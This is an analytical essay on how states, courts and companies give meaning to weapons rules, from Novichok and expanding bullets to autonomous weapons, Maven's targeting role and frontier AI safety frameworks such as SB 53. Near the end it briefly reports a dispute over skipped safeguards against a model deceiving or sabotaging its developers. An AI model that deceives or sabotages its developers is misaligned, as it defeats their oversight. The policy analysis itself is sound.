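Canfil's other case is meant to show a specific text failing. The Chemical Weapons Convention runs to about 200 pages and includes lists of chemicals, called schedules. The schedules did not include Novichok, a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret during the negotiations on the Convention. On March 4, 2018, an attacker used Novichok in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Canfil writes that Skripal, his daughter and four other people died, and that other states could not accuse Russia of violating the Convention because the agent was not on the schedules.

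Both claims are mistaken. Skripal and his daughter Yulia survived. On April 12, *OSCE statement on nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Wiltshire* (MacLeod, 2018) reported that their health was improving and that a poisoned police officer had left the hospital. One person, Dawn Sturgess, died after handling a perfume bottle that the attackers had used and thrown away. Britain's ambassador, Wilson, announced her death that July in *88th Executive Council session*.

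The legal claim fails because the schedules do not define chemical weapons. Article II(1)(a), in the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), covers all toxic chemicals "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention." A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill or harm through its action on life processes. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the general purpose criterion. For example, chlorine is lawful when used to treat a swimming pool but is a chemical weapon when loaded into an artillery shell. A nerve agent used to murder a defector is a chemical weapon whether or not the schedules list it.

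The drafters warned against this mistake in the Convention's annex on chemicals, which states that the schedules identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons" (reproduced in OPCW, 2019).

Britain readily alleged a violation. On March 14, 2018, Wilson, in *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 87th Executive Council session*, described the attack as a use of chemical weapons. AP reported that Britain told the UN Security Council that Russia was in "serious breach" because it had never declared its novichok. In April, according to ARY News' *Britain accuses ‘reckless Russia’ of breaking chemical arms ban*, Wilson said Russia's behavior "violates the CWC."

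Britain could not establish through the Convention who had carried out the attack. The OPCW confirmed Britain's findings on the identity of the nerve agent but not on its origin, according to Naharnet's *UK Calls for Security Council Meeting on OPCW's Skripal Attack Findings*. Russia denied responsibility. The UK government's *Statement from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* quotes a senior Russian official who argued that neither the Convention nor the OPCW had any "capability for providing assessments of what happened in Salisbury." The governments were arguing over the facts and the OPCW's authority, and hardly at all over whether a military nerve agent could be a chemical weapon.

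The missing entry did weaken monitoring. The parties must declare their work with listed chemicals and submit to routine inspections, so a laboratory that worked on an unlisted agent could avoid much of that scrutiny. To close the gap, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing two families of chemicals that, by one estimate, covered at least 300 billion possible molecules. Russia wanted those families to cover just seven. A compromise took effect in June 2020. That August, an attacker poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was still unlisted. The OPCW nevertheless stated that poisoning a person with a nerve agent counts as using a chemical weapon under the Convention.

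The corrected history supports Canfil's theory better than the original. Twice, a developer looking for gaps could get around the treaty's specific lists, while its general definition covered each new agent immediately. But Canfil's comparison between the two treaties no longer works, because the long, detailed one also contains a broad prohibition.

The attacks happened even though it was clear what the Convention covers. In December 2025, a British inquiry concluded that Russia was responsible for Sturgess's death, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Britain also accuses Russia of using toxic chemicals along the front line in Ukraine. General wording can remove a first user's best legal excuse, but a government does not need that excuse if it denies its conduct. A Hoover Institution essay attributes much of the Convention's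 strength to inspections and near-universal condemnation.

### From exploding bullets to expanding ones

States choose when to write rules for new weapons as well as how to word them. In *A matter of time* (*International Affairs*, 2025), Sarah Percy and Neil Renic examine three attempts to regulate a weapon before armies had used it widely: explosive bullets in 1868, bombing from the air in 1899, and blinding lasers in 1995. They argue that early rules are worth making even when they fail, because later negotiators can use them as a template.

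The rules on exploding bullets are good evidence on this question. By 1867, engineers had produced bullets that exploded inside a human body, where earlier ones went off only against something hard, such as an ammunition wagon. Russia offered to give them up if other countries did. The following year, 19 states signed the St Petersburg Declaration, which banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. At Britain's request, the ban applied only in wars between the signatories, which left Britain free to use the bullets in its colonies.

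In the 1890s, Britain began making the dum-dum, a bullet the Declaration's drafters had not foreseen. It expanded in the body instead of exploding. When members of Parliament asked whether it was lawful, the government answered that the Declaration covered only explosive bullets. Canfil's participants argued in much the same way when they had a specific text and a novel satellite.

Critics replied that the bullet violated the spirit of the Declaration, whose preamble condemned weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men." At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, claimed in openly racist terms that colonial enemies kept charging after ordinary bullets had hit them. The official leading the discussion pointed out that the proposed ban resembled language Britain had approved in St Petersburg. The conference banned expanding bullets, with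 support from governments that expected the ban to hurt mainly Britain. Britain accepted the ban in 1907, largely because holding out was damaging its reputation.

So the early rule did not cover the new bullet, but it helped the bullet's opponents get a rule that did. We can be fairly confident of that influence because the negotiators cited the Declaration when they debated its successor. The bans have also lasted. Trobec (2026) finds that their interpretation has shifted as armies have changed how they fight, but that their core is intact. The Hoover essay, however, calls the ban on expanding bullets "fragile without enforcement."

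A broad preamble is not necessarily enough. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Watts (2015) traces the history of the principle against unnecessary suffering after 1868. Nearly every state accepts the principle, but states still disagree about what it forbids. Some experts at a meeting in the 1970s objected to the phrase "unnecessary suffering" because they thought all suffering in war was unnecessary. Canfil could fairly answer that "unnecessary" is vague and that the theory predicts disagreement about vague words. But drafters of general rules about weapons usually end up with a word like that, since few governments would agree to ban a broad category outright.

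Watts thinks the success of a weapons rule depends largely on the weapon. States find it harder to give up an effective weapon, and the weapon's novelty and notoriety also matter. On this view, a first user that badly needs a weapon will evade almost any written rule.

### Blinding lasers

The ban on blinding lasers fits Watts's explanation well. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed that an international Red Cross conference condemn weapons designed to blind soldiers. Most governments knew little about the technology and thought it was science fiction. Campaigners had no victims to point to, so they compared the lasers to gas, which people already hated. In a 1994 pamphlet, the International Committee of the Red Cross recalled the soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

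Early in 1995, manufacturers advertised two laser weapons that could be used against people, and officials who had expected such devices only in the distant future began to take them seriously. The US Defense Department dropped its opposition to a ban and canceled its own program. States adopted the ban that October, and 110 had ratified it by July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. The ban's adoption so soon after the advertisements supports Renic's argument in *New Blog post* that the best chance to control a weapon comes when a battle-ready version seems imminent.

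The ban's specific text has held so far, partly because nobody with a strong interest in a blinding laser has built a novel one that would test it. Percy and Renic acknowledge that states saw little military use for the weapon, so few of them had a reason to look for a way around the text. The text also allows the lasers that armies did want. It bans weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, but does not cover range finders and other equipment that might blind someone by accident, or lasers that dazzle people for a few minutes.

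### Can a failed rule still be useful?

Aerial bombing is a much harder test of the template argument, because the early rules failed badly. The Hague conference of 1899 agreed to ban dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years, because balloonists could not aim and the delegates expected more accurate airships soon. Britain refused to ratify even this temporary ban.

When a second conference considered renewing the ban in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed renewal. Britain now supported a ban because aircraft threatened its naval advantage. Percy and Renic use this reversal to show that a promising weapon can also lead states that expect to fall behind to support regulation. There were too few such states to renew the ban, and it lapsed.

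The 1907 conference did adopt a different rule, which forbade attacking undefended towns "by whatever means." The phrase covered aircraft, which barely existed yet, as Canfil would recommend. "Undefended" was much less clear. A government could accept that the rule applied to aircraft and still claim that a city with a garrison or a few guns was a lawful target. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an airplane over Libya in 1911, and by 1918 all the major powers in the First World War had bombed enemy cities.

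Later attempts did no better for a long time. A commission of jurists drafted rules in 1923 that would have banned bombing to terrorize civilians, but the governments concerned never adopted them. At a disarmament conference in the early 1930s, the United States proposed abolishing bombers, but some delegates worried that countries could convert civilian aircraft to military use. Even after the destruction of the Second World War, states did not agree on formal rules for attacking targets on land from the air until 1977.

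Percy and Renic point out that governments and courts kept returning to the failed rules. The League of Nations invoked the 1923 draft when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s. In 1963, a Tokyo court treated the draft as customary law in its ruling on the atomic bombs. They add that in 1915 France felt a need to justify its first large raid on German factories, which it did by saying that the factories made poison gas.

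The Tokyo judgment is the strongest evidence here because the judges relied directly on the draft, although they awarded the survivors nothing. The French example is weaker because the idea that armies should spare civilians is much older than the balloon. A government that had bombed a factory town might have offered the same excuse even without a rule about aircraft.

It is also unclear how much the five-year ban contributed. It prohibited one method of attack regardless of the target. The 1977 rules instead allow bombing but restrict its targets, an approach that comes from the 1907 clause and the 1923 draft. Nobody copied the lapsed ban's approach, though it may have helped by putting air attacks on the diplomatic agenda.

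A failed ban can help the first users. After 1907, a government could argue that states had considered prohibiting attacks from the air and had chosen not to, so anything the remaining rules did not cover was lawful. This argument is respectable under the Lotus principle, and it would have been harder to make if nobody had proposed a ban.

Percy and Renic say that we can judge early rules only over the long term. This is reasonable, since weapons bans sometimes grow stronger with age, but it makes their claim hard to disprove. Given 78 years and two world wars, states would probably have written some rules about bombing anyway. To test the claim, researchers would need to compare weapons that had early rules with weapons that did not. Renic's wider project might allow this. According to an Oxford University seminar notice, it covers six cases and includes rules that states made during and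 after a weapon's spread. Anti-personnel mines would be a useful comparison because the campaign against them succeeded without an early ban to build on. Most states agreed to ban them in 1997, after armies had used them for decades.

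## Who is giving meaning to the rules on military AI?

States banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that lets its parties add rules for new weapons. Its parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013. Thirteen years later they have not agreed on binding rules for these weapons, and armies are already fighting with software that finds targets, ranks them or steers a drone into them.

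Governments agree that the law of armed conflict applies to military AI. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and avoid excessive civilian harm. The law doesn't specify how much of this a machine may do, and governments debate that question using a few phrases. Most come from campaigners, a Pentagon policy and UN drafts. Only one comes from a treaty, which creates a duty to review a "new weapon, means or method of warfare."

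### Control or judgment

The British campaign group Article 36 popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The International Committee of the Red Cross still uses it, for instance in its November 2026 appeal, *Autonomous weapons*. The US Defense Department had already chosen different wording in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

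The directive requires testing and training and, for some autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles don't need that approval. The directive doesn't require a human to approve every shot, though people often describe it that way. In 2018 the United States told other governments that "appropriate" was a flexible word and that human judgment did not have to mean manual control of the weapon.

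Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for an hour and destroy any tank it finds. The commander has studied the valley but can't contact the drone after launch. An American lawyer could say that the commander exercised appropriate judgment in choosing the place, the time and the type of target. A critic could reply that nobody controlled the decision to hit any particular tank. Another critic might accept the mission because the limits on time and area keep its effects predictable. "Meaningful" and "appropriate" are both vague in Canfil's sense, so replacing one with the other would not settle the case.

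The CCW's expert group tried to combine the two ideas. Its March 2026 draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control," according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. By the last day of talks, September 4, delegates were discussing "control and human judgment." With the words in that order, a lawyer could read "human" as describing only the judgment and argue that software may supply some of the control.

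Turkey, which exports armed drones, gave its own interpretation of the text before the group adopted it. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing law, and do not require constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia took a similar position a week later at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference. Russia called human control important for complying with the law but wanted to leave its "specific forms and methods" to each state.

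Panama complained at the same meeting that practical guidance on how to apply human judgment had dropped out of the report. In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had already asked governments to keep the detail in an earlier draft's paragraph on judgment and control. The states have thus agreed that humans must have some role, but each military can still decide how large that role is.

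### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

The group did agree on what it called a characterization. Paragraph 25 of its report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system."

In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari finds the new wording looser than the old. Earlier versions, such as the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), described a "functionally integrated combination." That phrase excluded, say, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, thought the new words meant the same thing,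 but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may strike, and the combination can change from hour to hour. Read literally, paragraph 25 might cover every part of the network that could contribute.

In den Bosch also stated some understandings for the record before the group adopted the text. One was that the characterization depends on what a system can do, not what its designers meant it for, since the group had rejected proposals based on purpose. The chair then distinguished a "specific group of targets," such as a particular formation that the attackers have picked out, from a category within which the system chooses targets. A drone sent after three tanks that an officer has seen at a crossroads would seem to fall outside the characterization, while a drone that hunts for any tank in the valley falls inside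 it.

That line resembles an earlier American one. Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 has defined an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. It treats a weapon as only semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Other bodies, including the ICRC, have long used similar language, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the group copied the Pentagon. But the United States wrote its version before the CCW talks began, and fourteen years after the directive, a consensus text divides weapons in roughly the same place.

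Many weapons used in the war in Ukraine come close to counting as autonomous. Most commonly, a pilot picks out a truck on a video screen, the drone locks on, and software flies the last stretch after jamming cuts the radio link. Because the pilot selected the target, most lawyers would not call the drone autonomous. They would if the drone lost the truck behind some trees and then attacked a different one, though the pilot might never learn of the switch.

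Some developers say they have gone further. In October 2023, *New Scientist* reported that the Ukrainian company Saker had used drones on a small scale to find and attack targets without human assistance, and that its software could recognize 64 types of Russian military object. If anyone died, this would be an autonomous strike under paragraph 25. The evidence comes mostly from the company, which has a commercial interest in the claim, and footage of an autonomous strike looks much like footage of a piloted one. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), a report on the November talks, still says humans are "for now" remotely in control of the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza.

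Less dramatic software, such as autonomous navigation, probably matters more. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that it raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs fewer than one and a half drones per hit instead of almost seven. No army under fire will give that up because of a disputed reading of the rules, and governments have barely objected to its use. Their silence is easy to explain because a human still picks the target, but it becomes harder to interpret as updates let the drone do more of the picking.

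### When the software only recommends

Paragraph 25, on its face, leaves out the kind of military AI that has had the largest visible effect this year. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to pick out objects in drone footage. It is now a system built largely by the software company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources and proposes targets, and a person then approves the strike.

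The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One American strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

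Maven's use in the campaign is well established, but it is unclear whether it played a part in the school strike. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). An outdated database entry could have led to the strike without any AI involvement, or Maven could have processed the entry and made it appear recently checked.

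A thousand targets in a day is one about every 86 seconds, though each approval may have taken longer, because many teams work in parallel and planners may have prepared much of the list months earlier. Whether an approval involved human judgment depends on the time and information the officer had. If an officer had ten minutes and the original images, the approval was judgment in the ordinary sense. If the officer had only a name, a location and a confidence score, the human role resembles the reduced one that Bode found among air defense crews.

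A legal review could examine this before the system enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would ever be unlawful. The United States and Turkey have not joined the protocol. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy, and Turkey told the expert group that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

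Lawyers could argue either way about whether Article 36 covers a program like Maven. The program doesn't injure anyone, and the missile it helps aim passed its own review years ago. But "means or method of warfare" is a broad phrase, and a program that changes which buildings an army hits is plausibly part of that army's method. Klaudia Klonowska, a scholar of military technology, argued for reviewing such decision-support systems in a 2022 article on Article 36. Sari's reading of paragraph 25 also supports review, because a program that supplies targets to an autonomous weapon might count as a component of that weapon.

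What such a review should cover is even less settled. A reviewer who tests a shell can be fairly sure that next year's shells will behave the same way, but testing Maven in January would have revealed little about a school whose entry was out of date in March. The review would have to cover how old the data may be, what the screen shows an officer in a hurry, and who checks the system after an update. France and the United States told the September meeting that the expert group had not resolved how to review modified systems. Meanwhile, the militaries that own these programs decide what to review and rarely publish the results, so other governments usually have nothing specific to accept or protest.

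### Law written into software

Some interpretation happens well before any review. Asaf Lubin, an American law professor, argues that engineers and their military clients build readings of the law into a system as they design it, often in peacetime. Lubin wants a *jus ante bellum*, a law that governs preparation for war, because many of the legal choices are already in the code when fighting starts.

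For example, under Additional Protocol I, an attacker who is in doubt whether someone is a civilian must treat them as one, but the protocol doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. A program that labels people as fighters needs a cutoff, so somebody has to choose a number.

Suppose the program gives each of 200 people an 80 percent chance of being a fighter, and its estimates are accurate. About 160 of them are fighters and 40 are civilians. If the cutoff is 80 percent, the program shows all 200 as possible targets, and if it is 95 percent, it shows none. The team that sets the cutoff decides what "doubt" means for those 40 civilians and may never have discussed it in legal terms. The estimates also depend on the training data. If the people who labeled that data counted every man carrying a radio as a fighter, they had already made a legal judgment that few military lawyers would think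 to look for there.

Companies help give meaning to the rules on military AI, a role that customary international law denies them, because a state that uses their product acts on whatever reading of the rules is built into it. Similarly, *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes companies as making the design choices that shape military AI long before deployment. UNIDIR has proposed voluntary guidelines on design, data, testing and later maintenance in its *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*.

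Exports spread the first movers' interpretation of the rules to other countries. Argüello (2026) expects most states to buy or license military AI rather than develop it, and worries that they will become dependent on their suppliers. A small country that buys a targeting program from a larger one may adopt the seller's idea of what counts as doubt without taking a position of its own.

Lubin's argument has a limit. An army, as the customer, also writes requirements and can insist on a cutoff it can change, which makes that choice easy to reverse. Readings of the rules that are hidden in training data are much harder to find and fix. They can't count toward customary international law because other states can't see them, but software can still entrench a reading that no government has ever accepted or even heard of.

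### Limits written into contracts

AI companies have also tried to restrict military use openly, in their contracts. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contracts to allow any lawful use, but Anthropic would not drop either restriction. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without a human.

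On February 27, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they looked like retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. Neither court had to decide what level of human control the law requires.

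OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI says the contract allows all lawful uses but bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. The contract cites Directive 3000.09, which calls for appropriate human judgment but doesn't list cases in which a human must be in control, so the reference to department policy may rule out very little. The department can also rewrite the directive, and whether that would change the limits on OpenAI's models depends on how firmly the contract is tied to the 2023 version.

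The Pentagon reasonably argued that the law, not a supplier, should decide how an army fights, but the meaning of "lawful" is unsettled. If a contract permits any lawful use, the department's own lawyers decide which uses are allowed, much as the drone memos let the executive branch judge the legality of its own killings. Naming a forbidden use in the contract avoids relying on those lawyers, but the restriction applies only to that supplier, and the department can quickly switch to another.

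Such limits occasionally have an immediate effect. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after reports that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft was able to enforce its terms of service without waiting for a court because the service ran on its own cloud. A company that delivers a model for use inside a classified network may not be able to see what the customer does with it.

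### Two years to write rules

In its report to the CCW's review conference in November 2026, the expert group recommended that the conference endorse the agreed elements and decide what to do next. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. The UN General Assembly had asked the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations."

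The UN talks on AI weapons ended in a compromise that gives countries two years to draw up rules, which may or may not be legally binding. The United States had proposed five years of talks on nonbinding guidelines, and Russia had delayed the opening by objecting to the agenda, according to NPR. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the watered-down result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The ICRC said it regretted the decision.

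The existing law of armed conflict binds whoever launches autonomous weapons, so NPR goes too far in concluding that they will stay "unregulated" for at least those two years. But that law has almost no binding rules written specifically for these weapons. The ICRC had asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, because it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which a machine would reliably spare civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also wanted to limit the weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus, by contrast, may carry troops in the morning and be full of commuters by the time a drone finds it. Earlier drafts had included the limit on objects, but the August text had neither that limit nor the ban.

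Russia sees no convincing case for extra restrictions on autonomous weapons, which it thinks could reduce harm to civilians. The United States praised the agreed paragraphs on human judgment and suggested that states voluntarily exchange information on their practice, which would "directly inform the elaboration of an instrument." India made a similar proposal. Sharing practice would be better than secrecy, but the states with the most autonomous weapons would supply most of the examples from which the rules are written. At the same meeting, Austria warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" and asked for immediate negotiations.

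States that want a treaty have another route, because Article 8 of the CCW lets a majority of the parties require a conference on a new protocol. Japan's delegate put the number of parties at 128, so a majority is 65, and Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties among the states ready to negotiate. But a government that likes the text may still not want to force a conference on the United States and Russia, and because the CCW usually works by consensus, those two could block the result. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned against moving the issue outside the convention.

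Systems like Maven belong to a separate, newer discussion about military AI in general. The first informal UN exchanges on the subject took place in Geneva from June 15 to 17, 2026. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that they could become a permanent forum, but doubts that this will happen easily, because the great powers are reluctant and the existing initiatives are fragmented. In 2023, the United States launched one of these initiatives, a voluntary declaration, and the Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits. General Assembly resolution 80/58 affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. Argüello notes that this includes design and procurement, which would at least put Lubin's concern on the agenda.

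### How far does the cyber comparison hold?

Diplomats have faced similar questions about cyber operations. UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (September 2026) examines which lessons from the cyber security talks could apply to future discussions of military AI, including where states converge, how they cooperate, and how they build accountability and confidence.

The political pattern carries over well. In both fields states agreed that existing law applies and then stalled on how, and in both the most capable states had reasons to keep their options open. National position papers may be useful again too, though they come slowly. UNIDIR's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026) counts only 37 states that have published positions on cyberspace. (The European Union's higher count includes regional texts.)

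Some of the voluntary cyber norms that UN experts agreed in 2015 also fit military AI. States promised to protect the integrity of supply chains and to report software weaknesses responsibly, and an army that buys a targeting program has the same worries. The promise not to let others use one's territory for wrongful cyber acts has no obvious counterpart for a program that ranks targets. On a related subject, UNIDIR's *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* observes that the overlap between AI and cyber security does not clearly belong in the UN's five-part cyber framework of threats, norms, law, confidence building and capacity building.

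The legal comparison with cyber operations is weaker. Much of the cyber dispute is about whether any rule forbids a quiet intrusion in peacetime. The rules on attacks plainly apply to a missile strike, and the argument is about how carefully a human must apply them. The evidence differs as well. The victim of a cyber operation may never notice it, while everyone in Minab knew that a missile had hit the school but couldn't know how the school came to be on a target list. So the confidence-building part of the cyber process may be the most useful to copy, if states can be persuaded to describe how they check their targets without handing over the software.

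### Which readings would be hard to undo?

The basic idea of an autonomous weapon, a machine that selects and engages targets without a human, comes closest to having an accepted meaning. It now appears in a consensus text, and governments that disagree about most other issues have negotiated on that basis. Turkey insists that the description is provisional, and the networks that worry Sari could still change which systems it covers. But a future treaty is unlikely to start from a different idea.

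Drones that finish an attack on their own after a human has chosen the target are already entrenched, because they are cheap and effective and too many forces depend on them. A treaty could probably still forbid autonomous weapons that hunt people, because fewer armies rely on them. Such a ban will become harder to achieve if the practice described in the Ukrainian reports proves to be common by the end of the two years.

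"Human control" remains disputed as a legal standard. In daily use, it is coming to mean only that a person approves what the software proposes. No state has publicly argued that a few seconds of approval satisfies the law, so nobody has had to answer that argument. But a force that has organized its staff and war plans around a thousand targets a day would find a demand for slower, better-informed approval very hard to meet.

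Whether states must review software that only recommends targets is still far from settled, and states could easily change their practice because few have committed to one. Contract limits are the least durable. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a large customer can replace a supplier's reading of acceptable use with its own as quickly as it can sign another contract.

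## Who is giving meaning to the rules for frontier AI developers?

AI companies wrote limits for themselves long before they argued with the Pentagon about limits in contracts. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out what the company would do if its models became capable of contributing to a catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them. The companies had decided what a safety framework looked like before any law required one.

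Developers acted first on two other unsettled rules: the EU's duty to report "serious incidents" and the fair use exception in US copyright law.

### What lawmakers took from the companies

Most company frameworks have an if-then structure. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the company adds safeguards.

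California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned this structure into a legal duty for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Its main clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic had asked legislators for something similar in its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, and it endorsed SB 53, saying the law would "formalize practices" that many frontier companies already followed.

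California added legal consequences. A developer may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The developer must also summarize for the state its assessments of risks from models it uses internally.

But the legislature left out the most demanding part of Anthropic's early policy, a commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind. SB 53 sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop and no test of whether a framework is adequate. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor."

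New York copied California's clause almost word for word. The version in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's clause requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each one. A one-sentence answer might therefore be enough under California's law, but it would be hard to defend under New York's.

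The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts led the drafting and took comments from companies. The code's safety rules, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, keep the company-written framework but require more of it.

| | Anthropic's policy before 2026 | SB 53 | EU code |
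|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Company chooses | Company chooses | Company chooses, but they must be measurable and include one the model has not reached |
| If safeguards fall short | Pause, with an escape clause | Follow the company's own framework | Proceed only if the company finds the risk acceptable |
| Changing the framework | Company may revise it | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days | Keep it "state-of-the-art" and log every change |
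| Outside check | Limited | Attorney general can sue | AI Office sees the unredacted framework |

The code therefore has its own version of the pause, but the company still judges whether the risk is acceptable. The company must justify that judgment to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

"State-of-the-art" may also tie the EU duty to industry practice. A company that weakens its framework while its rivals maintain theirs will fall behind the standard, but if they all weaken their frameworks together, each can argue that the standard has moved. SB 53 is tied to industry practice more loosely, by requiring developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices." Both texts therefore leave room for the kind of influence that Edelman found in employment law, where employers' routines became evidence of compliance.

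### Can a company revise its way out of a duty?

Anthropic revised its policy on February 24, 2026. The new version no longer implies that the company will pause if it can't keep risks acceptable, and it turns some of the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) explained that it could not meet the higher requirements alone, and that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment was already conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a similar exception, and Google has written that whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on what others do.

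The revision did not necessarily change Anthropic's duties in California, because Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. The commitments in its better-known policy may therefore differ from those the state can enforce. Any company has a reason to make fewer commitments in a document if the state can enforce them.

Suppose the framework a developer publishes under California's SB 53 promises that outside testers will examine every new model. In May the developer releases a model without outside testing. In June it deletes the promise and publishes its reasons. SB 53 seems to allow the June change, because it requires a justification but sets no standard for how good it must be. The May release still broke the framework in force at the time. If the developer had deleted the promise a week before the release, it would have a much better defense, and the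 public might not have learned of the change until after the model was out.

OpenAI has relied on clarification instead. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developers, which the framework seemed to require at that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous." OpenAI pointed to the safety report it had published with the model, where it had explained that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though it admitted it had no definitive test.

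OpenAI's reading is defensible if the framework was ambiguous, but the timing is awkward. A company that clarifies its own rule on the day it needs the narrower meaning is much like the government lawyers who redefined "imminent" before a drone strike. SB 53 helps the company a little, because its ban on misleading statements exempts those that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

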